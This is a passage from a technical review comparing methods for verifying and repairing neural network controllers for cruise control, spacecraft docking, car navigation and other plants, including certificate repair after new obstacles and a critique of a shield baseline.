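|---|---|
| Only the unsafe states, with no learning of the losing set | 163 s |
| Losing set learned during repair | 29 s |
| Part of the losing set computed in advance | 11 s |
| Losing set learned during repair, with full braking as the only alternative command | 5 s |
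| Exact losing set | 3 s |

For gaps of up to 100 metres, the search among 11 commands was no longer feasible without the exact losing set, because it had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which allows up to 285 billion command sequences. Trying only full braking solved the problem in 19 seconds, but many plants have no such obvious safe command.

### Docking and a car among obstacles

The docking experiment uses the same spacecraft equations and speed limit as the competition's unsolved instance, described by Sasaki and colleagues, but much else differs:

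| | Competition | Kresse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | one tanh network | three lookup-table circuits |
| Initial position, each coordinate | 70 to 106 | 70 to 120 |
| Duration | 40 s | until docking, over 850 s |
| Proof for all initial states | none | all three controllers |

Kresse and colleagues proved more than the competition requires, but for controllers that they trained themselves and that are easier to analyse. Their proof doesn't cover the competition's tanh network, which could still break the speed limit, so the competition's instance remains open. The result does show that other controllers can keep the spacecraft safe whichever of the instance's initial states it starts in, so none of those states is in the losing set.

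Of the three controllers, one passed without any changes. Another had been safe in every simulated run but needed changes to five cells before ReachECO could certify it. The third was safe in only 76 per cent of runs from the initial region and needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of its total, yet the patch nearly doubled the size of the circuit.

The controller that passed verification without repair still broke the speed limit in about 4 per cent of runs from a circle 130 metres around the target. The failing runs started outside the certified region, so they do not contradict the proof.

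The third plant, Car2D, uses the equations of the competition's navigation benchmark, with two obstacles, a different goal and a longer control period. Its controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but ReachECO found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells and certified the result in 42 seconds. Simulated runs almost never visited some of the repaired regions, so either the simulations had missed a rare failure or the over-approximation had produced a false alarm. If it was a false alarm, the original controller was already safe, and the change only allowed ReachECO to prove the controller safe.

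### Retraining and other patches

Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with several alternatives on cruise control, for gaps of up to 100 metres. In supervised repair, a verifier finds unsafe states, and the controller learns to brake fully in them while keeping its old commands in a sample of safe states. This repeats until the controller passes verification. They used BBReach as the verifier for the circuits and NCubeV for ReLU networks. REASSURE adds small patch networks around the faulty regions. STLGym continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on the robustness of the safety formula.

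| Method | Exact losing set needed | Certified | Time | States with a changed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| BBReach and supervised repair | yes | yes | 25 s | 97% |
| NCubeV and supervised repair | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| NCubeV and REASSURE | yes | no | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 13% |
| STLGym | no | no | 47 s | 41% |

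The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both methods repaired the same kind of circuit. ReachECO was about 12 times as fast and preserved far more of the original behaviour. The NCubeV rows are for ReLU networks, which take longer to verify regardless of the repair method.

REASSURE made the smallest changes, but its network was safer to begin with, crashing in 13 per cent of runs compared with an average of 25 per cent for the circuits. NCubeV could not check the patched network because it does not support that architecture, so the missing certificate does not mean the repair failed.

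STLGym did not make any of its five networks completely safe in simulation, and some scored much lower on their original reward. This drop is unsurprising because the new reward depended only on the smallest gap so far and no longer encouraged gentle driving. A reward for both safety and gentle driving would have been a stronger baseline.

### When a new obstacle invalidates the proof

A controller can also lose its safety proof without changing, for example when a new obstacle appears in a mine where a robot works. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a controller that has a neural barrier certificate. They keep both unchanged in most of the state space and work only in a box around the obstacle:

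1. They first keep the controller and recompute only the last layer of the certificate's network. The certificate is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the barrier conditions are linear in the weights, and a linear program can solve them quickly.
2. If no weights work, they also adjust the controller inside the box, using the remaining violation as a training signal.
3. If that fails too, they train a new controller and certificate for the box.
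4. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever a run can enter or leave the box.

The linear program checks the conditions only at grid points, so it needs a margin. Suppose the certificate's value can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point. If the value is at most −0.04 at each grid point, it is at most zero at every state.

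The condition on how the certificate changes from one step to the next needs a similar bound on the plant, which rules out abrupt resets. In the standard version of Mountain Car, one of the four test plants, the car's speed resets to zero at the left end of the track. A repair box away from that end avoids the problem, but Lv and colleagues do not explain how the original certificate accounts for the reset.

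The other plants were a pendulum and two small nonlinear systems, B1 and B2. Lv and colleagues added five obstacles to each plant, one after another. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 15.5 minutes, and each later one took 11 to 86 seconds. After all five, the average reward was 16.2 per cent lower than the original controller's.

Retraining from scratch succeeded within two hours in only three of the 20 cases. In those three, repair was on average 17.3 times as fast, ranging from 3.5 to 26 times. Lv and colleagues tried three learning rates for retraining but did not report starting from the existing controller, which an engineer would probably try first.

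Some of these repairs changed only the proof. On B1 and B2, the first step was enough for the third, fourth and fifth obstacles even when starting from the original certificate and controller, so the original controller had apparently avoided them already.

### Was the shield a fair baseline?

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield over 200 runs per configuration. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) presents this shield, designed for plants with too many variables for a grid. Before each action, the shield simulates the next state and checks whether a backup controller could bring the system from there to a safe resting state. If not, a planner searches for a better action that keeps such a recovery possible. The shield doesn't need to be computed in advance, but it requires simulation at every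 step.

With three obstacles, the repaired controllers succeeded in all runs. The table's last column, calculated from the times, gives the number of runs at which both methods take the same total time.

| Plant | Repair, total time | Shield, total time | Shield interventions | Success with shield | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 95.7 s | 573.2 s | 1,354 | 97% | 33 runs |
| B2 | 115.4 s | 158.6 s | 389 | 99% | 146 runs |
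| Mountain Car | 379.3 s | 1,010.0 s | 2,360 | 100% | 75 runs |
| Pendulum | 1,101.5 s | 1,841.0 s | 5,789 | 100% | 120 runs |

Testing over 200 runs favours repair, which takes a lot of work at the start and almost none afterwards. If the obstacle had disappeared after 20 runs, the shield would have taken less work overall on all four plants. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this and claim an advantage for repair only when the change is lasting.

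The 97 per cent success rate is harder to interpret because Lv and colleagues do not define a successful run. If success means completing the task, a shield that stopped safely in front of an obstacle would count as a failure. The six failures in 200 runs could also be safety violations. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their shield keeps the system safe if it starts in a recoverable state and the simulation is accurate, so violations could mean that the setup did not meet these conditions or that the implementation had an error. On B2 the difference is only two runs, which could easily be chance.

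They also do not report which backup controller they used, how far ahead the shield simulates, or how deep the planner searches. These settings matter because planning time grows exponentially with depth. The shield's total time works out at 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per intervention, so a shallower search or faster code might change the result.

The shield also appears to have corrected a controller that had never trained with it. Banerjee and colleagues designed their shield to be active during training, so that the controller learns from the planner and needs fewer corrections. In cruise control experiments, Brorholt and colleagues showed how much performance can be lost when engineers add a shield only after training.

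A shield computed in advance, like those from Uppaal Coshy, would have been a more natural comparison on such small plants. Most of the computation is done once, as with repair, but the shield works only with a finite list of commands.

Repair also takes time when a new obstacle appears. Repairing the pendulum controller after the first new obstacle took 15.5 minutes, and a real machine would have to stop or rely on a shield during that time.
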